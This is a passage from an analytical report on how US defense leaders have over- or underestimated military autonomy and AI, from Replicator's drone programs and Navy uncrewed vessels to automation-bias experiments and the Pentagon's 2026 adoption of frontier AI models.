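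Showing that Replicator changed the department as a whole is much harder. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the capabilities Replicator had started, and suggest that the program helped lay the foundation for the Army's plan to buy a million drones. But Congress and the Army were also watching the war in Ukraine and might well have spent the money anyway. Hicks and Sherman concede that it is still unclear whether the program had any lasting effect on how the Pentagon works.

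The two aims also differ in how easily anyone can check them. Hicks chose a number and a date partly because a visible result would persuade people who had grown cynical about reform. Cultural change has no deadline, so nobody can show that it is late.

### The Navy's drone boats

Allen expects historians to decide that Replicator mattered most at sea, because it pushed the Navy to buy uncrewed vessels and the software to coordinate them. He said the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. Replicator bought hundreds of small boats called GARCs (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft) from BlackSea Technologies.

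The 2025 tests went badly. In May, more than a dozen drone boats failed during an exercise off California, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible deaths, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Nana Bianca's *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Reuters reported two accidents that summer. In one, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In the other, a drone boat stalled because of a software fault, and another hit it and went over its deck. Reuters' sources blamed both software failures and human error. At an event in California in August, a BlackSea boat drifted away after its rudder failed, and the software on several other boats misidentified or missed objects.

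Kumar replied that the Navy was "blowing up some boats" and that this is what testing is for. She has a point, since a test program that never breaks anything is probably too easy. The news reports also don't give the number of successful runs, so nobody outside the Navy can calculate a failure rate.

The order of events is harder to defend, because the Navy was still finding basic faults in 2025, after Replicator had bought hundreds of the boats. The Journal's sources said that the GARC was not designed for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific, and that Navy officers had pushed for it without clearly understanding its limits. If the sources are right, the officers misjudged the conditions in which the boat would be useful, and better software would not have made it suitable for the Pacific. The Navy did not respond to the newspaper.

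### Orca and the larger vessels

The Navy's larger uncrewed vessels had been in trouble for longer. In September 2022, GAO found that Orca, an uncrewed submarine that Boeing is building mainly to lay mines, was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate. Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs* reports a later GAO finding that, because of the delays, the Navy might never make Orca a permanent program with its own place in the budget. The Navy also planned to merge its programs for medium and large uncrewed ships.

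GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains why the Navy has made so little progress with autonomous systems. GAO released it in June 2026 as the public version of a secret March 2025 report, for which its auditors interviewed more than 200 officials. The auditors found that the Navy had worked on autonomous systems for several decades but rarely turned its research into acquisition programs. Senior officials had recognized for more than ten years that the Navy needed to change, but they kept leaving before making the changes.

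GAO also blames the way the Navy divides its money. Separate offices for ships, submarines and aircraft set their own requirements and budgets, so an uncrewed boat competes for funds with destroyers. A sensor or navigation program that boats, submarines and aircraft could all use has no obvious sponsor. Competition for funds also encourages each office to fix the requirements for a complete vehicle at the start. The Navy did this with Orca and the large surface vessel, whereas commercial companies build a version, see what it can do and revise the requirements.

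GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) reported that the Navy's $4.3 billion estimate for 21 uncrewed vehicles left out the data storage and software that their artificial intelligence would need. Replicator's staff made a similar mistake the following year by starting with a count of hardware.

The Navy agreed with GAO's recommendations and has since put its autonomous systems under one executive. According to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, the Navy's new "marketplace" for medium-sized vessels requires a company to deliver a working product without first getting development money from the Navy. The manufacturer, rather than the Navy, therefore pays if a forecast proves too optimistic, though the requirement may also discourage companies that cannot afford to build a ship on speculation.

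The Navy's planning is stronger evidence than these delays that it misjudged autonomy. The Navy committed to detailed designs before it knew what the software could do, and left much of the software out of the budget.

### Western drones under jamming in Ukraine

Jamming can drown out the radio link that carries video to a drone's pilot, and it can block the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. Autonomy should help with both problems, because a drone that compares the ground with a stored map, or locks onto a target by sight, needs neither signal. Ukraine has therefore been the best available test of manufacturers' claims about autonomy.

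Several American drones did poorly in Ukraine. The Switchblade 600, one of the first systems Replicator chose, struggled there, according to the Journal's sources, and an Army intelligence center's analysis suggested that it would be vulnerable to jamming. The newspaper later reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Replicator's second group of systems, announced in November 2024, included the Altius-600.

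AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, replied that it had improved the drone extensively after years of work in Ukraine and that the new version copes much better with jamming. It defended the price of around $100,000, compared with about $1,000 for a typical first-person view drone, by saying that a Switchblade can destroy an air defense or missile launcher. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly, which is a more convincing answer for failed tests than for failures in combat. Skydio, which makes small reconnaissance drones, was the most direct. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told the Journal in 2024 that its earlier model was "not a very successful platform on the front lines," and the company designed a replacement that changes radio frequency when it detects jamming.

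AeroVironment's improvements did not help Replicator. According to the Journal's sources, the Army declined to buy the newer Switchblades because waiting for them would have caused delays. As with the Sergeant York, a fixed date discouraged officials from waiting for a better weapon.

These reports rely mostly on unnamed sources, some of whom may work for competitors, and none includes a hit rate that would allow a fair comparison. Most of Ukraine's own first-person view drones also failed to reach their targets, so the American drones were not unusual in suffering from jamming. But they cost far more, and officials had selected them as examples of autonomy.

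Allen said that most first-person view drones in Ukraine in the summer of 2025 were guided through a wire, which jamming cannot affect, and that he would not have predicted this a year and a half earlier. A chip that could aim the drone at a weak point on a tank would have doubled the drone's price, though he expected it to become affordable within about two years.

### The successor

In late summer 2025, the Pentagon moved the first phase of Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under Special Operations Command. A separate task force took over the second phase, which focused on defense against drones.

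DAWG began with $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article, the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, more than 50 times what Replicator was meant to cost over two years. Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The rest depended on Congress passing a special spending bill, which would give DAWG up to five years to commit the money. In October 2026 Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion from such a bill (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Two weeks earlier he had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

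DAWG's leaders seem to have learned from Replicator's trouble with software. The Pentagon's acting comptroller said the group was working with technology companies and testing tools for directing many drones at once. The military is also putting Shield AI's autopilot on LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, and wants software that can run on many kinds of airframe.

The size of the request is harder to justify from the evidence. Officials have not published a count of what Replicator delivered, and the Pentagon inspector general's investigation of the program, announced in July 2024, was still unfinished in January 2026. Drones have proved useful in Ukraine, as supporters can point out, but most of those that did had human pilots. Coordinating large mixed fleets was the part of Replicator that had worked least well, though the five-year limit would let DAWG wait for better technology.

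### What the Drone Dominance competitions measure

Drone Dominance, which DIU also runs, has the simpler aim of buying more than 200,000 cheap one-way attack drones by 2027. Companies compete in a series of events called Gauntlets, where military operators fly the drones and the best performers receive orders. The first, at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones.

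*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) describes the second Gauntlet, a competition held at Fort Carson, Colorado. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies, an average of about 81 sorties per model. The companies were ranked separately for long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top-ranked companies.

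DIU reported that all 11 models it evaluated at long distance reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. Some of that improvement is probably real, since the companies had several months to work on their designs. But the new figure covers fewer than half the models, so some of the increase may come from leaving out drones built for short distances.

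The Gauntlets are much better evidence than a manufacturer's own demonstration, because military operators fly the drones and the companies compete against each other. They have some features of an operational test, but the publicized results cover sorties, distances and rankings, not how the drones performed under enemy jamming.

Those results measure a drone together with its pilot. A model could rank highly because its software steers well in the last few hundred meters or because its pilot has a clear picture and responsive controls, and the ranking would be the same either way. That is reasonable for a program meant to buy large numbers of weapons like those in Ukraine, and the 60,000 drones may be a good purchase. But the results are not evidence that the Pentagon can field autonomous systems at scale, which was Replicator's promise. To measure autonomy, testers would have to cut the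 pilot's link partway through the flight and count how many drones still find the target. Two more full Gauntlets are due, the next about six months after the second.

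## What the cases share and how senior officials form beliefs about AI

The table below compares the nine cases. The two barriers have separate rows, as do Patriot's two wars, because officials held a different belief in each.

| Case | What leaders believed | Evidence they saw | Who disagreed | Error | What corrected it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in Laos | Bombing was stopping most supplies | Sensor counts, pilots' claims | CIA and Pentagon intelligence analysts | Too high | Invasion of 1972, after four years |
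| Gaza barrier | The fence would prevent a crossing | Years of small incidents | Few on record beforehand | Wrong conditions | Attack of 2023, after 22 months |
| Sergeant York | Proven parts would quickly make a good gun | Contractors' reports, partial tests | GAO, later the independent test office | Too high | Operational test of 1985, three years after production approval |
| DARPA's robot vehicle | It would cross open country by a set date | Experts' estimates, which a manager had raised | Vision researchers, two members of an advisory board | Too high | Cancellation in 1988, after more than four years |
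| Patriot, 1991 | It destroyed almost every Scud | "Probable kill" signals | Physicists at MIT, Israeli officials | Too high | Outside reviews, after about a year |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews could trust it to identify targets | Routine drills, success against missiles | John Hawley | Wrong conditions | Two shootdowns, 11 years after Hawley's warning |
| Armed drones | They were poor substitutes for crewed aircraft | Aquila's failure, Predator's crashes | A few generals and members of Congress | Too low | Use in war, after about five years for Predator |
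| One-third target | A third of the Army's new combat vehicles could be unmanned by 2015 | Assurances from the Army and Boeing | National Research Council | Too high | Missed deadline, after 15 years |
| Project Maven | Software would soon lighten analysts' work | A startup's demonstration | Special operators in Somalia | Too high at first | Complaints and retraining, over several years |
| AI dogfights | A simulator win showed readiness for real combat | A 5–0 score | Missy Cummings, DARPA's own managers | Wrong conditions | Live flights since 2022, with secret scores |
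| Replicator | Thousands of autonomous systems within two years | Knowledge of drones already in production | Bill Greenwalt, CNAS | Too high | Missed deadline, after two years |

Leaders overestimated a system in seven of the 11 rows, were wrong about the conditions in three, and underestimated a system in one. Several of the overestimates were mainly wrong about dates. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, links such errors to Amara's law, a saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law fits the robot vehicle and armed drones well, but it is hard to test because it doesn't define the short run.

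### Sellers and sponsors

Companies and program offices gain when leaders think well of a system. This incentive helps explain the misjudgments about the Sergeant York, the Patriot's record in 1991, DARPA's robot vehicle and the one-third target. It doesn't explain the misjudgment in Laos, where the scientists who proposed the sensors had no product to sell, or the doubts about armed drones, since General Atomics had every reason to promote Predator.

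Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar who studies large construction projects, distinguishes honest optimism from "strategic misrepresentation", in which people deliberately distort forecasts to win approval. He and his colleagues examined 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten had cost more than planned, and that the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, so many of the low estimates must have been deliberate.

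That argument is strong against random error as an explanation but weaker against shared optimism, because each new team can sincerely believe its own project will be different. Whether forecasters are honest still matters for choosing a remedy, because better data on past projects would help an honest forecaster, while a dishonest one would need a penalty.

In DARPA's program, Robert Cooper knowingly exaggerated the threat from Japan, but he seems to have sincerely expected the vehicle to meet its dates. Lin thinks outsiders usually can't tell deliberate exaggeration from sincere error. A program manager's first concern is keeping the program alive, and candor about its faults mostly helps the programs competing for the same money. The manager may also come to believe the optimistic version, because people tend to accept welcome evidence if they can and unwelcome evidence only if they have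 to.

Caspar Weinberger's decisions as defense secretary in the 1980s suggest that the available evidence matters as much as a leader's temperament. He canceled the Sergeant York after a poor operational test. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, could not be tested this way because the shield did not exist, and Weinberger defended it by saying that its goal was so desirable that the country would find solutions to any problems.

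### Feedback and the certainty trough

Poor feedback fits more of the cases than overselling does. In Laos, in Gaza and in the 1991 Gulf War, leaders learned about each system mainly from the system itself or from the people running it. Reports to Congress on the Sergeant York left out why a test was shortened, and the scores of the live AI dogfights are secret.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He found that the engineers who measured a missile's accuracy had some doubts about their figures because they knew how many assumptions the figures depended on. Officials who supported the missile but did not produce the figures had very few doubts. People outside the program, such as supporters of bombers, had the most. MacKenzie called the low level of doubt among the supportive officials the "certainty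 trough." It is a rough pattern drawn from interviews and documents, not a measurement.

The dogfights almost exactly fit the pattern in which people close to a machine doubt it more than senior officials further away. DARPA's program managers limited their claims, senior officials said the software was ready, and Missy Cummings called the contest theater. The Patriot in 1991 also fits, since its chief engineer knew how little a "probable kill" proved while General Schwarzkopf announced a perfect record. The Sergeant York does not fit, because the few officials who followed its development closely were among the most optimistic. The general who built the Gaza barrier was also confident in it. People close to a machine seem to doubt it mainly when their job includes measuring how well it works.

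Two other cases do not fit the feedback explanation at all. The National Research Council plainly warned the Army about ground robots, and the Army's own readiness scores showed that most of the technology was immature. The problem in that case was what officials did with accurate information. The reports of Predator's frequent crashes were also accurate, and more such reports would only have strengthened the doubts.

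### Narrow success and general ability

In several cases, a real success encouraged officials to expect much more than it justified. Sensors that worked around the small base at Khe Sanh made the system in Laos look better, and a fence that stopped individuals seemed able to stop an army. The Patriot's success against missiles was not evidence that it could recognize an airplane.

Lin describes an experimental image-recognition program that developers trained to find surface-to-surface missiles, using data from one sensor that showed a single missile at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. A commander who saw only the confidence figure would have had no reason to doubt the program's answers. In another trial, marines who hid under cardboard boxes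 or turned somersaults got past a system trained to recognize how people walk.

The explanation doesn't fit the one-third target, because no ground robot had yet succeeded at anything comparable. It applies in reverse to the doubts about drones, since Aquila's failure made drones in general look worse than they were.

### Service culture

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* that beliefs shaped the American arsenal of unmanned weapons more than calculations of effectiveness did. By their account, two ideas were especially influential: that new technology brings revolutions in warfare, and that the country should risk machines instead of soldiers. Each service's idea of its own identity then affected which machines it bought. John Warner's reasons for the one-third target fit this account well, since he talked about casualties and offered no evidence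 about robots.

Culture is a less reliable guide to whether officials will overestimate or underestimate a system. A fighter pilot who led the Air Force campaigned to get Predator, although pilots' pride is blamed for the service's slowness to arm drones. Lin emphasizes a different part of military culture, the "can-do" attitude that encourages officers to take on nearly impossible jobs. He cites RAND's finding that managers of Future Combat Systems felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. If culture can explain both excessive doubt and excessive confidence, it predicts little unless someone says beforehand which part of it will matter.

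### Rivals and stretched budgets

Fear of a rival helped win money for DARPA's program and for Replicator. It does not explain the misjudgments in Gaza, where Israeli leaders underestimated their enemy, or in 1991, when officials exaggerated the Patriot's record after the war had started.

Kendrick Kuo makes the more precise argument that innovation can weaken an armed force when its commitments grow faster than its resources. Leaders then gamble on a new capability and cut older ones to pay for it before they have good reason to believe the new one works. His main example is the British Army, which reorganized around tanks between the world wars and then fought poorly in North Africa.

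Future Combat Systems came close to Kuo's pattern, because the Army planned to give up heavy armor for an unproven network. Israel also had too few tanks ready near Gaza, although the reason may have been tight budgets rather than faith in the fence. Kuo's argument doesn't fit Maven, which added software without removing the analysts.

An experiment by an officer at the Army War College suggests that rivalry may have little effect on trust in AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that senior officers trusted an AI system about equally whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted it. His earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), reported that officers can approve AI weapons they don't trust. Fear of falling behind could therefore lead officials to buy a system without changing what they believe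 about it.

### Gambles that officials took knowingly

Some leaders may not have misjudged anything. The Pentagon said it had deliberately accepted the Sergeant York's risks, and a Replicator official said her office had knowingly bet on unfinished systems. Warner said his target was partly meant to get attention. Research agencies are supposed to fund projects that may fail, and Lin points out that nobody would develop anything new without some optimism.

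When officials say a program was a deliberate gamble, one way to check is to see whether they limited their losses in case it failed. The Air Force did this with its new uncrewed jets by making their software replaceable. The Army did not do it with Future Combat Systems, whose crews would have been in danger if the network failed, or with the Sergeant York gun, whose contract options came due whether or not it had passed its tests. By this standard, the jets look like a deliberate gamble, and the two Army programs look more like misjudgments that officials later described as gambles.

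The explanation does not work at all for Gaza or for the Patriot in 2003. Nobody has suggested that commanders knew the Gaza barrier might collapse in ten minutes and accepted the risk.

Of the six explanations, poor feedback and reliance on narrow successes fit the most cases. Overselling better explains how programs get started than why leaders keep believing in them.

### An experiment in nine countries

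Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice from a machine. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

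In most rounds the participants then received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right. Participants could then change their answer, and the researchers measured how often they did.

They also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, experience and familiarity. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

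The curve was steeper for familiarity, meaning how much people had heard about AI from friends, family or the news. On that measure, the rate rose from 19 percent to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent. That could matter for senior officials, who are more likely to hear a great deal about AI than to work with it.

People could change their answers because the advice was good, so a higher rate of changing answers does not by itself show too much trust. The upper end of the curve also depends on only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions correctly. The differences of five to ten percentage points are real but modest.

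### Cadets and Israeli soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

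Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that about 8 percent of cadets' answers and 18 percent of the public's followed it, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

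The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520 rounds. The researchers analyzed 516, so the count seems to include many cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the apparent distrust.

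They also cite a case in which distrust was deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. They say the ship's systems had correctly identified the plane, but the crew rejected the identification.

The largest military experiment found more distrust of AI than trust in it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports on 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a close copy of a real AI targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment that Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues, with matching results. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when they received more detail about the information behind a recommendation. Shereshevsky found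 no automation bias but cautioned that this was a single study.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching. The reader noted that the study mentions reports of Israeli operators approving targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that commanders had instead decided how much uncertainty to accept. If so, operators approved targets quickly because of a policy rather than because they trusted the system too much.

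Neither experiment can show what happens after months of routine use. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more mistakes of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Patriot crews had years of drills in which to learn that the computer was right, while participants in an experiment use the machine for a few minutes. Simulations published by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people do not always defer to a machine and sometimes give its advice no weight.

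### Senior officers and national security specialists

Lushenko's experiment came closest to studying the people who buy weapons. In October 2023 he asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55, to imagine the US Army using a new AI system in a large war. Each officer rated nine versions of the system, which differed in features such as precision, human control, civilian deaths and who regulated it. He converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

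| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Some human control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers preferred precise systems that a person partly controlled, which suggests that they reason sensibly about AI when they know its properties. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the officers in the experiment knew how precise the system was and how many people it would kill. Officials in the nine cases had to work these things out from reports that were often incomplete, and most of the errors began there.

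*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 specialists conducted between April and July 2026. About 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They thought the main obstacles to military use of AI were people and institutions, including poor training and slow purchasing, rather than the technology. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent, so experience in government had not brought them close to agreement.

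The sample leans toward people already interested in the subject, since more than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, and Philip Reiner warn that officials can rely on AI too much in one area while dismissing it in another. The table shows a similar mixture of errors.

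### From operators to decision-makers

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public as a stand-in for officials because few officials had long experience with AI and identifying aircraft is a job for junior personnel. The later West Point study weakens their argument, because cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians did. If cadets with four years or less of military education differ that much from civilians, officials with thirty years in government might also differ from the public. But the study cannot show that training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and the surveys were three years apart.

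A more basic difference is that the experiments mostly test whether an operator accepts one recommendation, while a deputy secretary decides whether to spend a billion dollars on a system after reading summaries that other people wrote. The officer survey is closer to that decision, but it measured attitudes toward imaginary systems, and its participants were colonels and commanders rather than political appointees.

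Its date also matters, because officers who answered questions about AI in 2023 may now have quite different views. In early 2026, faculty panels gave four commercial AI models the US Army War College's oral examination for senior officers, and all four passed (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*).

A better experiment would give senior officials the kind of file that reached Weinberger or Hicks. It could contain a contractor's summary, a video of a successful demonstration and a test report that describes a serious fault on a later page. Researchers could vary the order of the documents and who wrote them, then ask the officials what the system can do. None of these studies did that, so the evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident is relevant to senior officials but doesn't establish that they overrate AI for that reason.

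### What cases chosen for error cannot show

All nine cases are in the table because someone misjudged something, so they can show how such errors happen but not how often. The error rate depends on the total number of programs, since nine errors would be 75 percent of 12 programs but less than 1 percent of 2,000. The seven high estimates also do not show that overrating is more common than underrating, because an underrated system may never be funded, and unfunded systems leave few records.

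The explanations for these misjudgments have the same problem. Sellers promote successful weapons as well as failed ones, and officials feared the Soviet Union when they bought both. Showing that overselling causes misjudgment would require finding less overselling in programs that leaders judged correctly.

One of those programs is the automatic ground-collision system that the Air Force has installed on F-16s since 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had passed out over Arizona in 2016.

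The system is automation in the strict sense. Its designers worried about trust from the beginning, so they put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing crashes. Pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering. Feedback was also unusually clear, because a jet either clears the ground or does not. But engineers had flown early versions in the 1980s, so a critic could also cite the system as an example of slow adoption.

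Lin lists less dramatic successes. The Air Force uses a program called PANDA to predict which parts will fail on more than 3,000 aircraft, and another program helps early-warning satellites detect missile launches sooner. He gives no error rates for either, so they are weaker evidence than the pilots' rescues. Other successes of this kind include the expert system that helped the Pacific Fleet assign ships in the 1980s and the Patriot's engagements of actual missiles in 2003.

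GPS shows that the usual skeptics can be wrong as well. In 1977 GAO criticized the program because its intended users had not formally established that they needed it. During the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. The American military now depends on GPS so heavily that it worries about losing it. GAO's complaint was about procedure and did not predict that the satellites would fail. Still, a leader who always followed the auditors would have avoided the Sergeant York but might have delayed GPS.

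To measure how common misjudgment is, researchers would need to list programs at their start, before anyone knew which would fail. They would record what leaders said each system would do, then compare that with later operational tests. Flyvbjerg's team made this kind of comparison for the costs of roads and railways. GAO's yearly assessments track the cost and schedule of major weapons, but not what the approving officials believed the weapons could do.

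## Frontier AI models in defense: which errors carry over

Most of the machines in the nine cases did one job, but a frontier AI model can do many, from writing code to summarizing intelligence reports, and its seller cannot list everything buyers will try. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has been offering such models to a workforce of about three million, so officials can try them themselves. The models change every few months.

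### The 2026 strategy and GenAI.mil

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set current policy in a memorandum issued on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out to become an "AI-first" force and started seven projects, each under a single leader. One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years."

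The project with the widest reach is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff commercial AI models, mainly for office work. It began with Google's Gemini. In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials also plan to put the models on secret and top secret networks.

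The department also uses AI outside GenAI.mil. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February, a total that includes older systems such as Maven.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study systems more advanced than today's, including any that approach general human ability. The committee's report is due at the end of January 2027.

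### What senior officials say

Officials have talked much more about speed than about what the models can do. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying "Speed wins; speed dominates." In the strategy he wrote that the models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day" and that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade. He also wrote, without giving evidence, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means that a model does what its makers and users intend.

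*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. Robert Gates made a similar complaint about drones in 2008. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, has rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament." But he told a conference in September, "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me." His concern is that the department lacks the computing capacity, and he wants staff to use models no larger than each job needs.

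Unlike General Schwarzkopf's claim of 33 out of 33, none of these statements contains a figure that anyone could later prove wrong, so it is hard to say whether these officials overrate the models. The strategy's clearest claim is that delay is the bigger danger, and that could be right even if the models do less than Hegseth expects.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A dispute began that fall, when the Pentagon asked to put Claude on GenAI.mil. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that officials objected to terms of use that barred autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. They wanted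 the terms to allow "all lawful uses," and in January Hegseth ordered similar language for all the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and on 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to a court order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

The news site Bot Mutiny summarizes the department's reasons in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael pointed to Anthropic's power to change the model and its safeguards. He also cited an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him wonder whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch."

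Two courts have disagreed, ruling under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called the ban "illegal and baseless." On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate ban by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

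The dispute was mainly about who decides how the Pentagon uses a model, and only indirectly about what the model can do. But the usual roles were reversed. Ford had a strong incentive to tell the Army that its gun was ready, whereas Anthropic refused uses its customer wanted and lost a large contract. A supplier's refusal can be a useful warning because it goes against its commercial interest, but it can also reflect a moral objection, which is not evidence about reliability.

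Because the ban keeps Claude off their systems, officials probably also have less direct experience of one leading company's models and must rely more on what others report.

### Suppliers that score their own product

Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, helped the Army score the system's performance in 1991. AI companies publish many of the first figures about their own models, so the same error could easily recur. One claim from 2026 shows how outsiders can check such figures.

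In April Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Those organizations were to use it to secure their software. The announcement was a warning, but it was also good publicity, because withholding a model as too dangerous to sell makes it sound very capable.

To hack into a program, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the code and then write an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found it unclear how much Mythos had improved flaw-finding in practice.

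The company's claim was therefore partly right. On the old trend, a model as good at exploits as Mythos would have appeared around November 2026, so an official who dismissed the announcement as marketing would have lost about seven months of preparation time. But the evidence did not show that Mythos was far better than earlier tools at finding flaws. Epoch AI had only public evidence, much as Theodore Postol had only television tapes of the Patriot.

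Two companies have since given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

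This is a clear improvement on the Patriot's scoring. But the companies invited the evaluators, whereas federal law requires the independent test office to report on a major weapon before full production. The evaluators also study the models in general, so even a frank report would not show whether an Army staff plans better operations with a model than without one.

### Benchmarks in place of operational tests

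A benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of problems with checkable answers, so it resembles a specification test. The Sergeant York met 141 of its 163 specifications but still could not protect troops.

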